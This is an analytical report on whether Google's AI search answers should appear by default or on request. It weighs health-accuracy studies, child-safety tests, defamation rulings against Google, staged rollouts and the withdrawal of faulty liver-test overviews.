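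Overviews lost 89% of the missing accuracy points by leaving something out, so a score of 54% does not mean that 46% of the statements were wrong. The 22.2% covers only the questions for which physicians had listed a specific error to avoid, such as checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. That is about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those tested. But 28% of the overviews that passed the general check still made one of the listed errors, so a broad test of accuracy can miss the mistakes doctors worry about most.

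The questions were much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words. The physicians had also written their lists with longer chatbot answers in mind, which probably lowered the scores for completeness. When Agnoli and colleagues looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer, their main conclusions held. Results could still differ for very short searches, such as the five-word "is ferritin of 14 low".

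The test also casts doubt on citations as a sign of quality. After correcting for errors by their checking software, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements they could check, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues had found 95% for health, but from only 74 overviews about trending topics. One overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Yet overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others, so patients can't judge a health overview by the number of links beside it. This may be because the model answers mostly from its training, or because Google's system looks for suitable links after writing the answer.

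Google has since started sending the hardest overview questions to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which may have improved on these results. Oumi's two rounds suggest that a new model can remove a large share of the errors within months.

### What people would have learned from links

None of these tests measured what people would have learned from the ordinary results. The Decoder made this point about Oumi's test, and it also applies to the other two, which rated the credibility of ordinary results but didn't test the answers people took from them. An overview that is wrong 9% of the time would be an improvement if links misled people 20% of the time.

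Comparisons of the answers themselves tend to favour AI over search engines. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* cites earlier evidence that language models answered about 80% of yes-or-no health questions correctly, compared with 50% to 70% for search engines. In *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* (Ren and Sun, 2026), experts rated the quality of responses to 45 questions about straightening teeth, and the median score was 4.0 for the models and 3.5 for the search engines.

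The advantage can disappear when ordinary people use the models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases, significantly less often than the other group. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

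Many people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models are now old, and people can correct a chatbot but not an overview. But a search query usually gives even less information than a chatbot message, so a high score on HealthBench's detailed questions might not carry over to search either.

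In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to the search page. They asked each of 261 people one yes-or-no question: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, melatonin with jet lag, or traction with lower back pain. According to the medical reviews they used, only melatonin works. One group searched with ten links. Another had the same kind of page with an AI overview on top, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked the question directly.

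Of the people who saw only links, 65.9% answered correctly. That fell to 43.2% among people shown an overview that gave a wrong answer, though they were about as confident as the first group. A third group saw the same overview but also had a chatbot that coached them in checking sources, and 52.2% of them answered correctly, which was not reliably different from the group with links. Bink and colleagues note that earlier research found a similar effect from wrong featured snippets, so the problem predates generative AI.

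A third of the people who had only links also got the answer wrong. "Yes" appeared about twice as often as "no" in the short extracts in the results, and when people's first click was on an extract with a clear answer, that answer was "yes" 97% of the time. Across all three groups, 89% were right about melatonin, but only 42% about antioxidants and 33% about traction. An accurate overview could therefore help most with treatments that do not work, because searchers and websites both lean towards the answer that they do.

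The experiment had no group with a correct overview, so it measures the harm from a wrong one but not the benefit of a right one. A wrong overview cut the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points. If 9% of overviews were wrong, as in Oumi's February test, the correct ones would need to raise the share by 2.2 points to offset the harm. If 22% were wrong, they would need to raise it by 6.5 points. Either gain is plausible, because the share among people with links could rise by up to 34 points. But this calculation treats every wrong answer as equally harmful, and someone who wastes money on antioxidants is harmed much less than someone who ignores internal bleeding.

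### Counting only the people the default adds

Comparing the two defaults requires weighing small benefits for many people against large losses for a few. The comparison needs to include only people who would see a generated answer under one default but not the other, unless having to ask for an answer changes how people read it.

Showing answers by default is better than showing them only on request if the value it adds, summed over all kinds of search, is more than zero. For each kind, the added value is the number of searches, times the extra share that show an answer when answers are the default, times the average net value of an answer to the people who would not otherwise have seen one.

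All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that showing answers by default adds them to an extra 30% of a million searches. In 990,000 of the million, an answer would bring an average gain of 0.01. In the other 10,000, which are about dangerous topics, it would bring an average loss of 1.

| Kind of search | Number of searches | Extra answers under default-on | Net value of each | Total |
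|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 297,000 | +0.01 | +2,970 |
| Dangerous | 10,000 | 3,000 | −1 | −3,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | | −30 |

Default-on comes out slightly worse, although 99% of the extra answers are, on average, worth having. If the trigger withheld answers from half of the dangerous searches, the loss would fall to 1,500 and the total would become +1,470. A better trigger can therefore reverse the result without changing the default. If the trigger also withheld answers from a tenth of the ordinary searches by mistake, the total would still be +1,173.

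A loss of 1 is only 100 times the ordinary gain, or about 17 minutes if an ordinary answer saves ten seconds. The loss is an average, so it would be about the same if one dangerous search in a thousand caused 12 days of illness and the other 999 did no harm.

The people the default adds may also differ from the average user. Frightened people may be likely to press a button anyway. If default-on added only 10% to the dangerous searches instead of 30%, the loss from those searches would be 1,000 and the original total would become +1,970. But people who would never have asked may get less out of an ordinary answer. If their gain were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the original total would fall to −1,515. A survey of average user satisfaction can't distinguish between these cases.

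Nobody outside Google can fill in the table with real numbers, and Google may not be able to either:

- The extra share is unknown without a trial of the two defaults, and it could differ between kinds of search.
- The gain from an ordinary answer is unknown too, since Agarwal and Sen's experiment measured satisfaction rather than what people learned.
- The number of dangerous searches depends on what people meant by their queries, which often isn't clear from the words.
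- For the loss in a dangerous search, Agnoli and colleagues provide something like an error rate, and Bink and colleagues show how far a wrong answer can sway people. Neither followed anyone to see whether they came to harm.

The last of these matters most. In the example, raising the loss from 1 to 2 changes the total from −30 to −3,030, and reasonable guesses about the loss from a missed diagnosis could easily differ by a factor of two.

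### Who pays for a false answer

The person harmed by a wrong overview is usually the reader, but a false claim about a person or company also harms its subject, who may never have seen it. Courts have so far dealt mainly with this second kind of harm.

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews. Two publishing companies had sued after overviews linked them to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons. The overviews answered in their own words, starting with "Yes", and used their own headings. They connected the publishers with other firms, although none of the linked pages did. And because no website had made the false claims, the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google were not responsible.

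German courts normally hold a search engine liable only after someone has told it about an obvious violation, partly because the internet would be unusable without search. The Munich court did not extend this protection to overviews. It reasoned that overviews are convenient but not essential, because people can already find their way around the internet with links.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that an overview looks like a complete answer, so users generally have no reason to check it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every link. Research on clicks broadly supports the court, since people open fewer pages when they see an overview.

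The publishers had also struggled to get the text corrected. Their lawyer complained by letter and email on February 2, and Google answered that it could not process the email and referred them to an online form. A similar overview still appeared on February 10. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and made it pay 80% of the costs. The publishers lost on two statements because one was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the other did not appear in the overviews.

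The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that other German courts are moving in the same direction. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but it dismissed the case because the overview was not false. A Hamburg court held a chatbot's invented claim unlawful, and a similar case from Hamm can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

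American law is less settled. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In January, a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the mistake, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that a search in November 2025 still brought up the claim.

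In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, falsely accused him of sexual assault. The judge relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). One of the larger questions is whether Section 230, which protects American websites from liability for what other people post, covers text written by a company's own AI. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't.

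The Munich court's main argument, that Google wrote the text, would seem to apply equally to an answer behind a button. Opt-in would still help the companies that the false claims are about, because fewer people would read them. But those companies would have no say in whether the claims are shown, since searchers would decide whether to press the button.

These rulings offer little to the patient with the ferritin result. A company can save a copy of a false overview and point to lost customers. A patient would probably have to show what the overview said on a particular day, that they relied on it, and that they would otherwise have seen a doctor in time. Reliance can matter even in a defamation case. In 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false statement had not believed it. Most people harmed by wrong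 health information will never be able to prove it, and many won't know that the overview was wrong. Unless regulators or courts find another way to make Google pay for such errors, patients will bear nearly all of the losses, including patients who never asked for an AI answer.

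## Children, people in crisis and patients

A wrong overview does less damage when the reader can spot the mistake or knows someone who will. Children, people in a mental health crisis and patients without a doctor often have neither protection. They may also have the fewest other sources of help, so they could benefit most from a good answer.

### Which children the default adds

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Three quarters had used or interacted with AI summaries in search results, more than had used any other kind of AI:

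| Age | Had used AI summaries in search | Had used AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 67% | 58% |
| 13–15 | 80% | 71% |
| 16–17 | 80% | 77% |

Children usually have to open a chatbot on purpose, so the gap between the columns roughly indicates which children see AI answers only because search shows them by default. The gap is nine points for children under 16 and three for older teenagers. The true effect is probably larger, because a child who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as one who sees overviews every day. But more than half of the youngest group had used a chatbot, so showing AI search answers only on request would not keep AI away from them.

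The survey's text gives these figures as shares of all children, but a note under the chart gives them as shares of children who use AI. The text is probably right, because the 823 chatbot users mentioned elsewhere in the survey are about 68% of all participants.

Many of these children would struggle to judge an answer. Only 35% of those surveyed knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. Among children who used AI of any kind, 57% had asked it about their health or body (42% of those aged 9 to 12), and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

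### Common Sense Media's tests

In July 2026, Common Sense Media gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its lowest safety rating, "unacceptable risk". Between May 19 and July 1, its researchers had tested both features using a parent-supervised account for an 11-year-old and an unsupervised account for a 15-year-old. Google's SafeSearch filter was on throughout. The seven sets of tests included over 2,600 interactions and covered mental health, age-appropriate content, homework, history, bias, recent events and deepfakes. The features treated the two ages alike, so the researchers combined the results.

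The mental health tests used 652 prompts about 13 conditions. For both AI Overviews and AI Mode, the researchers judged that 214 prompts clearly called for a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews supplied one for 58% of these prompts and AI Mode for 77%.

| Subject of the prompts | AI Overviews gave a hotline or referral | AI Mode gave a hotline or referral |
|---|---|---|
| All 214 that called for one | 58% | 77% |
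| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Mania | 11% | Not reported |

Some of these sets were small, with 40 prompts on eating disorders and 32 on mania, so their percentages are less certain than the overall ones.

Some of the failures were bad answers rather than missing ones. AI Overviews sometimes reassured a user about a dangerous symptom, went along with an apparent delusion or encouraged drug use. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline whose number stopped working in 2023. AI Mode also made serious mistakes, such as giving hangover tips when the 15-year-old's account disclosed daily drinking. Across both features, only 2 of 60 responses about substance use suggested talking to a trusted adult.

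### The automatic feature did worse

In these tests, AI Mode, which children would have had to click through to reach, was safer than the answers shown by default. The default would therefore have exposed more readers to the less safe product.

One reason for the difference is that AI Overviews treat each search separately, while AI Mode also uses earlier searches in the session. After several searches about weight and exercise, a tester described a physical sign of an eating disorder. AI Overviews suggested ordinary skin complaints, but AI Mode connected the sign to the earlier searches and urged emergency care. Common Sense Media concludes that Google already has safer technology and has chosen not to use it in overviews. But this technology requires keeping track of a child's searches, and in the same assessment Common Sense Media criticises Google for having no special privacy defaults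 for them.

Cost may be another reason. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, suggested that Google might use a cheaper and faster model for overviews because so many more people see them, but he added that "we don't know" (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*). If he is right, showing answers to everyone makes each answer worse, which would be a strong argument for opt-in, because a company could afford a better model for the smaller number of people who ask.

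It would not be decisive, though, because Google can keep the default and spend more on selected searches, as it now does by sending hard questions to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. This would help a child in crisis only if Google's system classifies a short, indirect message as a hard question.

### Google's objections

Google said the assessment used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that did not reflect how people search. It also said it could not recreate or verify the findings and that hotlines appear when relevant, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*.

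The first objection is partly right. The researchers wrote the prompts, so the 58% doesn't measure how often real children in crisis would see a hotline. All the accounts were also in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Google adjusts its answers by location. But children in distress can be ambiguous too, and AI Overviews missed 29% of the explicit statements about suicide.

The failure to recreate the results is weaker evidence, because the same search can produce different answers. In the history tests, 43% of repeated, identical queries produced materially different answers. Google had also seen a draft of the assessment and said it had changed how the features handled some of the prompts, which would make the original answers harder to reproduce. Because answers vary, a single shocking one proves little, and the overall rates deserve more attention. Google could test those rates against its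 own search records, but Common Sense Media says Google publishes no safety figures by age.

The assessment's funding is another possible source of bias. Axios reports that Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and that its Youth AI Safety Institute currently receives none from Google, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisation says its funders have no role in testing or scoring, and it has also criticised ChatGPT and Claude. A bias against Google could have affected the overall rating, which rests on judgment, but is much less likely to explain why one Google product did better than another.

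### What a hotline score measures

Common Sense Media requires a product to respond properly to at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. American standards for crisis services aim to reach everyone, and the national 988 crisis line requires its centres to screen every contact for suicidal thoughts. But human responders don't achieve 100%, so Common Sense Media chose a figure near the top of the range found in studies of crisis lines. AI Mode passed the test for suicidal thoughts, but neither feature came close to 95% overall.

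The pass mark has no penalty for false alarms, so a search engine that showed a hotline after every search would score 100%. Common Sense Media says offering crisis resources to someone who doesn't need them causes no harm. But the two reviews it cites are about asking people whether they have thought of suicide, which is different from showing them a phone number.

Google told Klein that assuming a user was in crisis could be harmful. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) gives some support to this view, arguing that a teenager who opens up for the first time may feel dismissed by a standard helpline message and be less willing to seek support again. That argument concerns chatbots that refuse to continue a conversation. A phone number above ordinary search results interrupts much less, so false alarms probably do less harm in search, and missing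 a suicidal child can be fatal. A high pass mark is therefore reasonable for explicit statements, but harder to justify for ambiguous ones without knowing how often the system would be wrong.

A phone number is also only part of a good response. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), co-written by psychologists, says that when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, an AI should respond with compassion, check for immediate danger, offer resources suited to the person's age and location, encourage them to contact professionals or people they trust, and follow up. An overview can do some of this, but it can't have the conversation that the rest requires. AI Mode could, although *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports that most guidance advises against relying on AI as a crisis resource. The same paper notes that many people in acute distress use general chatbots anyway.

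### Removing the answer or improving it

Common Sense Media recommends that Google turn off AI answers by default for minors and standardise its responses to people in crisis. These two measures address different failures, though people debating the default often treat them as the same remedy.

Removing the generated text would stop Google from endorsing drug use or reassuring someone about a dangerous symptom, but it would not add a hotline where none had appeared. Links alone can also be dangerous. After one indirect expression of suicidal thoughts, AI Mode returned only a list of links, two of which led to forums where users discuss suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media did not report how often a page without AI features would have shown a hotline, so its 58% could be better or worse than what children would get if Google turned overviews off.

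Google already shows a crisis box with some ordinary results, without needing a generated answer. The assessment recommends a standard version, with phone numbers that Google checks regularly and matches to the user's location. Google could therefore check everyone's searches for signs of crisis, show the box when it finds them, and still generate text only on request. Better detection would help children under either default.

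The same distinction applies to medical emergencies. Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to disable overviews for questions that are too complex or risky, or to replace the advice with a referral to a doctor. Their results support the second option. Overviews earned 52% of the available points for accuracy and completeness on high-risk questions, compared with 27% on low-risk ones, largely because they sent people to care with the right urgency in 95% of emergency conversations. If Google removed those overviews, some people might miss a warning they needed. There is much less reason to keep the rest of the advice, because without the points for referrals, the score on high-risk questions falls to 36%, slightly below the 41% for medium-risk ones.

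That 95% is no reassurance about how AI handles searches about suicide. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined several sets of questions for testing health AI, including HealthBench, which Agnoli and colleagues used, and found that less than 0.7% of the queries concerned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. An AI system can therefore score well on these tests while handling such searches badly.

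### Parents looking up baby care and pregnancy

Parents make decisions for someone who can't question an answer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which more than 80% of pregnant women said online information had at least a medium influence on their decisions. Only 42% reported checking it with their doctors.

Hu and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. They took most from real Bing searches and reworded others to sound more positive or negative. Only 11% of the overviews suggested consulting a health professional, compared with 7% of featured snippets. This fits poorly with Google's statement that it often adds such advice to health answers. But many questions about babies don't need a doctor, and there is no agreed list of those that do, so the 11% figure doesn't measure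 error.

On 322 pages, Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, and about a third of these pairs conflicted. In 19% of the pairs, the two answers gave different numbers, such as different durations for a condition. Another 12% differed in other ways, for example by attaching different conditions to the same advice, and 2% directly contradicted each other. One conflict was over whether it is safe to eat feta during pregnancy. The cheese can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. The comparison doesn't show which answer was wrong. A parent who notices a conflict has a reason to look further, but most of the overviews in the audit appeared without a snippet to compare.

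Links would not necessarily have served these parents better. Among the websites that appeared most often, social media and shopping sites made up 17% of the sources in overviews but 35% of the ordinary results. But when Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in health overviews with only the top five ordinary results, the cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility. Overviews may therefore use better sources than the results page as a whole, but slightly worse ones than the links people are most likely to read.

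The audit also provides rare outside evidence that Google withholds some bad answers. The pages' code contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and some of the hidden ones included anti-vaccination content. This supports the argument that a default-on product can protect people by controlling when answers appear. Google's models have changed several times since April 2025, so both the good and the bad results may be out of date.

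### Ordinary questions from patients

Most searches about mental health come from people who are not in immediate danger. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) studied the websites that AI Overviews, ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited in June and July 2026 when answering 20 questions, such as how doctors diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder. Commercial health sites were the largest group in AI Overviews, with 26% of citations in answers to English questions. Another 8% went to social media and video sites, mostly YouTube, compared with 1.5% or less for ChatGPT and Perplexity. These figures don't show that the answers were wrong, because a commercial site can be accurate and a hospital can publish a video, but they give patients more reason to check an answer's sources.

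In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, people thought aloud while searching for health information. About a third mentioned AI Overviews. Five said they skipped them, and most of those who read them had doubts. One remembered the AI Overview advice about eating rocks. Nobody reported ending a search at the overview. This is more careful behaviour than click records suggest, perhaps because people take more care when a researcher is listening.

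There is little evidence about older patients. The audits of health answers used test accounts or automated searches, so they can't show how people of different ages read an overview. Agarwal and Sen compared people above and below 37, which is too low a cutoff for studying old age.

### People with nobody else to ask

The strongest reason to show answers to vulnerable people is that many of them can't easily get help elsewhere. Someone waiting weeks for an appointment may learn from an overview that a symptom needs urgent attention. Overviews are also free, and a person ashamed of a problem can read one without telling anybody.

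In an early 2026 survey described in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), 65% of adults who used AI for health advice gave speed as a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* cites estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults use generative AI for mental health support. Common Sense Media reports that among children who use AI, 63% of Black children and 62% of Latino children had asked it about their health or body, compared with 51% of White children. These figures are consistent with AI filling gaps in care, but they don't show that users lacked a doctor or that the answers improved their health.

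They also fit an opt-in design fairly well, since most people who use a chatbot for support have chosen to open it. The default matters more for people who would benefit but would never ask, perhaps including some of the Hindi speakers whom Google's head of Search has in mind. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that 30% of AI Overview responses to mental health questions in Hindi cited no sources, which leaves readers no easy way to check those answers. The rate is uncertain because they collected only 30 such responses, to three questions.

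When patients have poor access to care, a right answer helps them more and a wrong or incomplete one can do more harm. An overview might correctly tell the patient with the ferritin result that 14 is low and suggest iron tablets, without mentioning that a doctor should look for internal bleeding. A patient with an appointment next week would probably learn about that check then. A patient with no doctor might take the tablets, feel better and never find out why the iron was low.

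## What staged rollouts and withdrawals show

A defender of default-on answers would say that Google can find and correct an omission like that. A company can release a feature to successively larger groups and watch for problems at each stage (a staged rollout), or withdraw or narrow the feature after release (a rollback). Google has done both with AI Overviews, and Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts for about six months in 2025.

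### From volunteers to everyone

Google announced its first generative search answers in May 2023, as an experiment called Search Generative Experience. The announcement, *Supercharging Search with generative AI*, acknowledged "known limitations" in language models and promised to limit the types of query that would get an answer. To use the experiment, people had to sign up, search in English in the United States, and use either Chrome on a computer or Google's app. On May 25, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023) said that Google was starting to admit people from the waitlist.

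Ten months later, some Americans who had never signed up began to see overviews. Schwartz's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* reported that the test covered a small percentage of US traffic and only certain queries, such as how to get marks off painted walls. Google told Schwartz it wanted to learn how a more general population would find the feature. Tom's Guide's *Google is testing generative AI in its main search results* pointed out that people who opt in to experiments tend to be power users. In April 2024, Google extended the test to a "small slice" of logged-in users in the UK, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI overviews launch in UK*. Google had never offered the opt-in experiment there, so no British volunteers had tried the feature first.

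The US launch followed on May 14. Reid (2024) wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that people had already used overviews "billions of times" in Search Labs and that hundreds of millions would have access that week. Google still planned to give some additions, such as meal planning and video questions, to volunteers first.

Google therefore tested overviews in stages, but the last step took them from a small percentage of US traffic to the whole country in less than eight weeks. Google did not name a result in any of these announcements that would have made it stop or wait. Without such a rule, a staged rollout still gives a company information, but outsiders can't tell whether any result would have changed the launch date.

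### Glue, rocks and the first fixes

The advice about glue and rocks spread on social media within days of the launch. In *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, Roytburg (2024) describes one overview that suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of glue into pizza sauce and another that recommended running with scissors as exercise. BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* describes a reporter who asked whether gasoline would cook spaghetti faster. The overview's answer was no, but it included a recipe for spicy spaghetti made with gasoline. Google called the errors "isolated examples".

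Google first removed individual answers, some of them soon after people had shared them. A spokeswoman said the company was "taking swift action" on certain queries, according to Business Insider. At the end of the month, Google announced broader fixes. It limited the use of satire, restricted forum posts and other user-written material where they could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped.

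Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression. That is a good reason not to use social media posts to count errors. Google encouraged people to run the searches themselves, but a search shows only the current answer, and by then Google had removed some of the bad ones.

The glue advice soon came back. Roytburg reported on June 12 that The Verge, a technology news site, had asked how much glue to put on pizza and received the same recommendation. This time, the overview cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake, so restricting forum posts would not have prevented the repeat. When Fortune's reporters then tried several searches about pizza and glue, they got no overview.

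Google may also have made overviews much rarer for a while. The marketing firm BrightEdge reported that the share of results with an overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge's queries did not represent ordinary searches. If Google did cut back, the reduction did not last, since Similarweb and Semrush found overviews on more than 40% of searches in July 2026.

### What a trial can rule out

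Statisticians can use a simple calculation called the rule of three to work out what a year of testing and billions of uses can establish about serious faults.

If each exposure to an overview independently has the same small probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10 million with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30 million exposures with no serious harm.

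The last column below applies each bound to about 5.9 billion overviews a day, which assumes 5 trillion searches a year and an overview on 43% of them.

| Exposures with no serious harm | Highest rate the trial can't rule out | Serious harms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | About 180,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | About 590 |
| 2 billion | 1 in 670 million | About 9 |

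Google now shows 30 million overviews about every seven minutes, so even a successful trial with 30 million exposures would not rule out hundreds of serious harms a day. But Google's trial was much larger, so size was not the main weakness of its testing. If "billions" means at least two billion, and nobody had reported a serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 670 million.

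The rule assumes that someone notices every harm. A person who reads that their liver results are normal and skips a follow-up appointment has no reason to complain. If they become seriously ill a year later, they may not remember the search, and their doctor won't report it to Google. If Google heard about only one in every thousand serious harms, it would need 30 billion exposures without a report to rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million. Two billion would rule out only rates above about 1 in 670,000.

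The rule also assumes that the volunteers resemble the public. People who join a waitlist for an experimental search engine are probably more comfortable with technology than most people and quicker to doubt an odd answer. They may also ask about different things. If one volunteer search in 100,000 were about liver tests, a billion searches would include only 10,000 about liver tests. Even if none of those led to harm, the rate of harm for liver-test searches could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

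Testing on a share of ordinary traffic removes most of the difference between testers and the public, if Google chose that share at random. Such a test shows the answers to people who have not agreed to test them, and it doesn't make those people any better at noticing a believable mistake.

Exposures are not independent either. If a thousand people ask the same question and see nearly the same answer, Google learns little more than it would from one of them. Changing the model also weakens the evidence from earlier exposures. Reid wrote that the launch version used a new Gemini model built for Search, so at least some of the billions of uses in Search Labs presumably involved an older one.

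Google's figure of fewer than one policy violation in 7 million unique queries is based on the violations Google found, and is not an upper bound calculated with this rule. By this rule, Google would have to check 21 million queries and find no violations to show a rate that low, and it did not say how many it had checked. Counting unique queries also gives a question that one person asked the same weight as a question that a million people asked.

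A company can get around the reporting problem by having experts grade a random sample of answers. This works well for common faults. If one health answer in ten leaves out something important, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such answer. Sampling is impractical for rare faults because the sample might need to include 30 million overviews, which is too many for doctors to read.

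### The liver tests

The best-documented withdrawal since 2024 involved a fault that a doctor could have spotted in a single answer. Outsiders had warned about Google's AI Overviews on health for some time. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (November 2025) criticised one that mixed unproven wellness claims with sound dental advice. The Guardian then investigated health overviews more widely, and its findings included wrong guidance for people with pancreatic cancer, according to Digital Watch's *Concerns raised over Google AI Overviews and health advice*. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, is dated January 2, 2026.

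The Guardian had also asked, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The overview listed numbers without allowing for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said the tests appeared in bold, so readers could easily miss that the numbers might not apply to the test they had taken. She added that the overviews didn't warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

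On January 11, The Guardian reported that overviews no longer appeared for that question or for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed this two days later and found short extracts from websites in their place. But The Guardian still got overviews for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing those examples.

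Google would not comment on individual removals, but it told The Independent that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. The list could still mislead a patient even if every number in it were accurate and well sourced. Agnoli and colleagues later found that most of the accuracy points health overviews lost were for omissions.

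Google's reply also suggests why testing might not have caught the problem. If its clinicians would approve such an answer after a newspaper complained about it, they would probably have approved it before release. More testers or a longer trial would not have helped, because Google and the charity disagree about what counts as a fault. A published standard for health answers would at least show outsiders whether Google requires a warning that normal results don't rule out disease.

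Google has not retreated from health searches since then. In March 2026, it dropped "What People Suggest", which used AI to organise online discussions of medical conditions. Google said it was simplifying the results page and denied that safety was the reason, according to eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026). In September, Agnoli and colleagues still got overviews for 96% of their health questions. Schwartz reported in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (2026) that, by October, Google was allowing ads for some pharmaceutical products in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google does not seem to have said whether it changed how overviews explain the normal range of a blood test.

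### Blocking a query or fixing the fault

The simplest way to withdraw a bad overview is to add the query to a list of phrases that can't trigger one. This takes little time and may protect many people if the query is common. But a patient can ask about liver test results in dozens of ways, and the list covers only the wordings someone has added.

The liver overviews were faulty because they gave a range without saying whom it applied to or what a normal result could miss. To fix this for all blood tests, Google could set the trigger to withhold overviews for any question about a normal range, which would also remove some good answers. Or it could change the answers so that they always include advice to use the range on the patient's own laboratory report and a warning that a normal result does not rule out disease. Either change should also affect the overview for "is ferritin of 14 low",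 which a block on liver queries would leave unchanged.

In its 2024 post, Google wrote that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one" and that it works on updates covering broad sets of queries, including ones it has not yet seen. It also mentioned established processes for removing responses that break its policies. Google evidently uses both methods, so an outsider who sees that an overview has disappeared can't tell which one Google used.

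Google's first removals in January 2026 look like blocks on single queries, since two wordings lost their overviews while close variants kept them. Android Authority reported that Google had removed overviews only for specific flagged phrases. But Storyboard18 reported that a few hours after The Guardian's report, none of the variations in a separate check brought up an overview. Google may have blocked the newly published phrases too, or made a broader change. Overviews can also come and go by chance. A better check would use wordings that no journalist had published and include questions about other blood tests.

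Google still offered to answer the liver questions in AI Mode, which users could open with a click, so the removal changed the answers from default-on to opt-in. That makes sense if the danger comes from people reading an answer they did not seek, but if it comes from the missing warning, Google still needs to add the warning for people who click.

### Apple's false headlines

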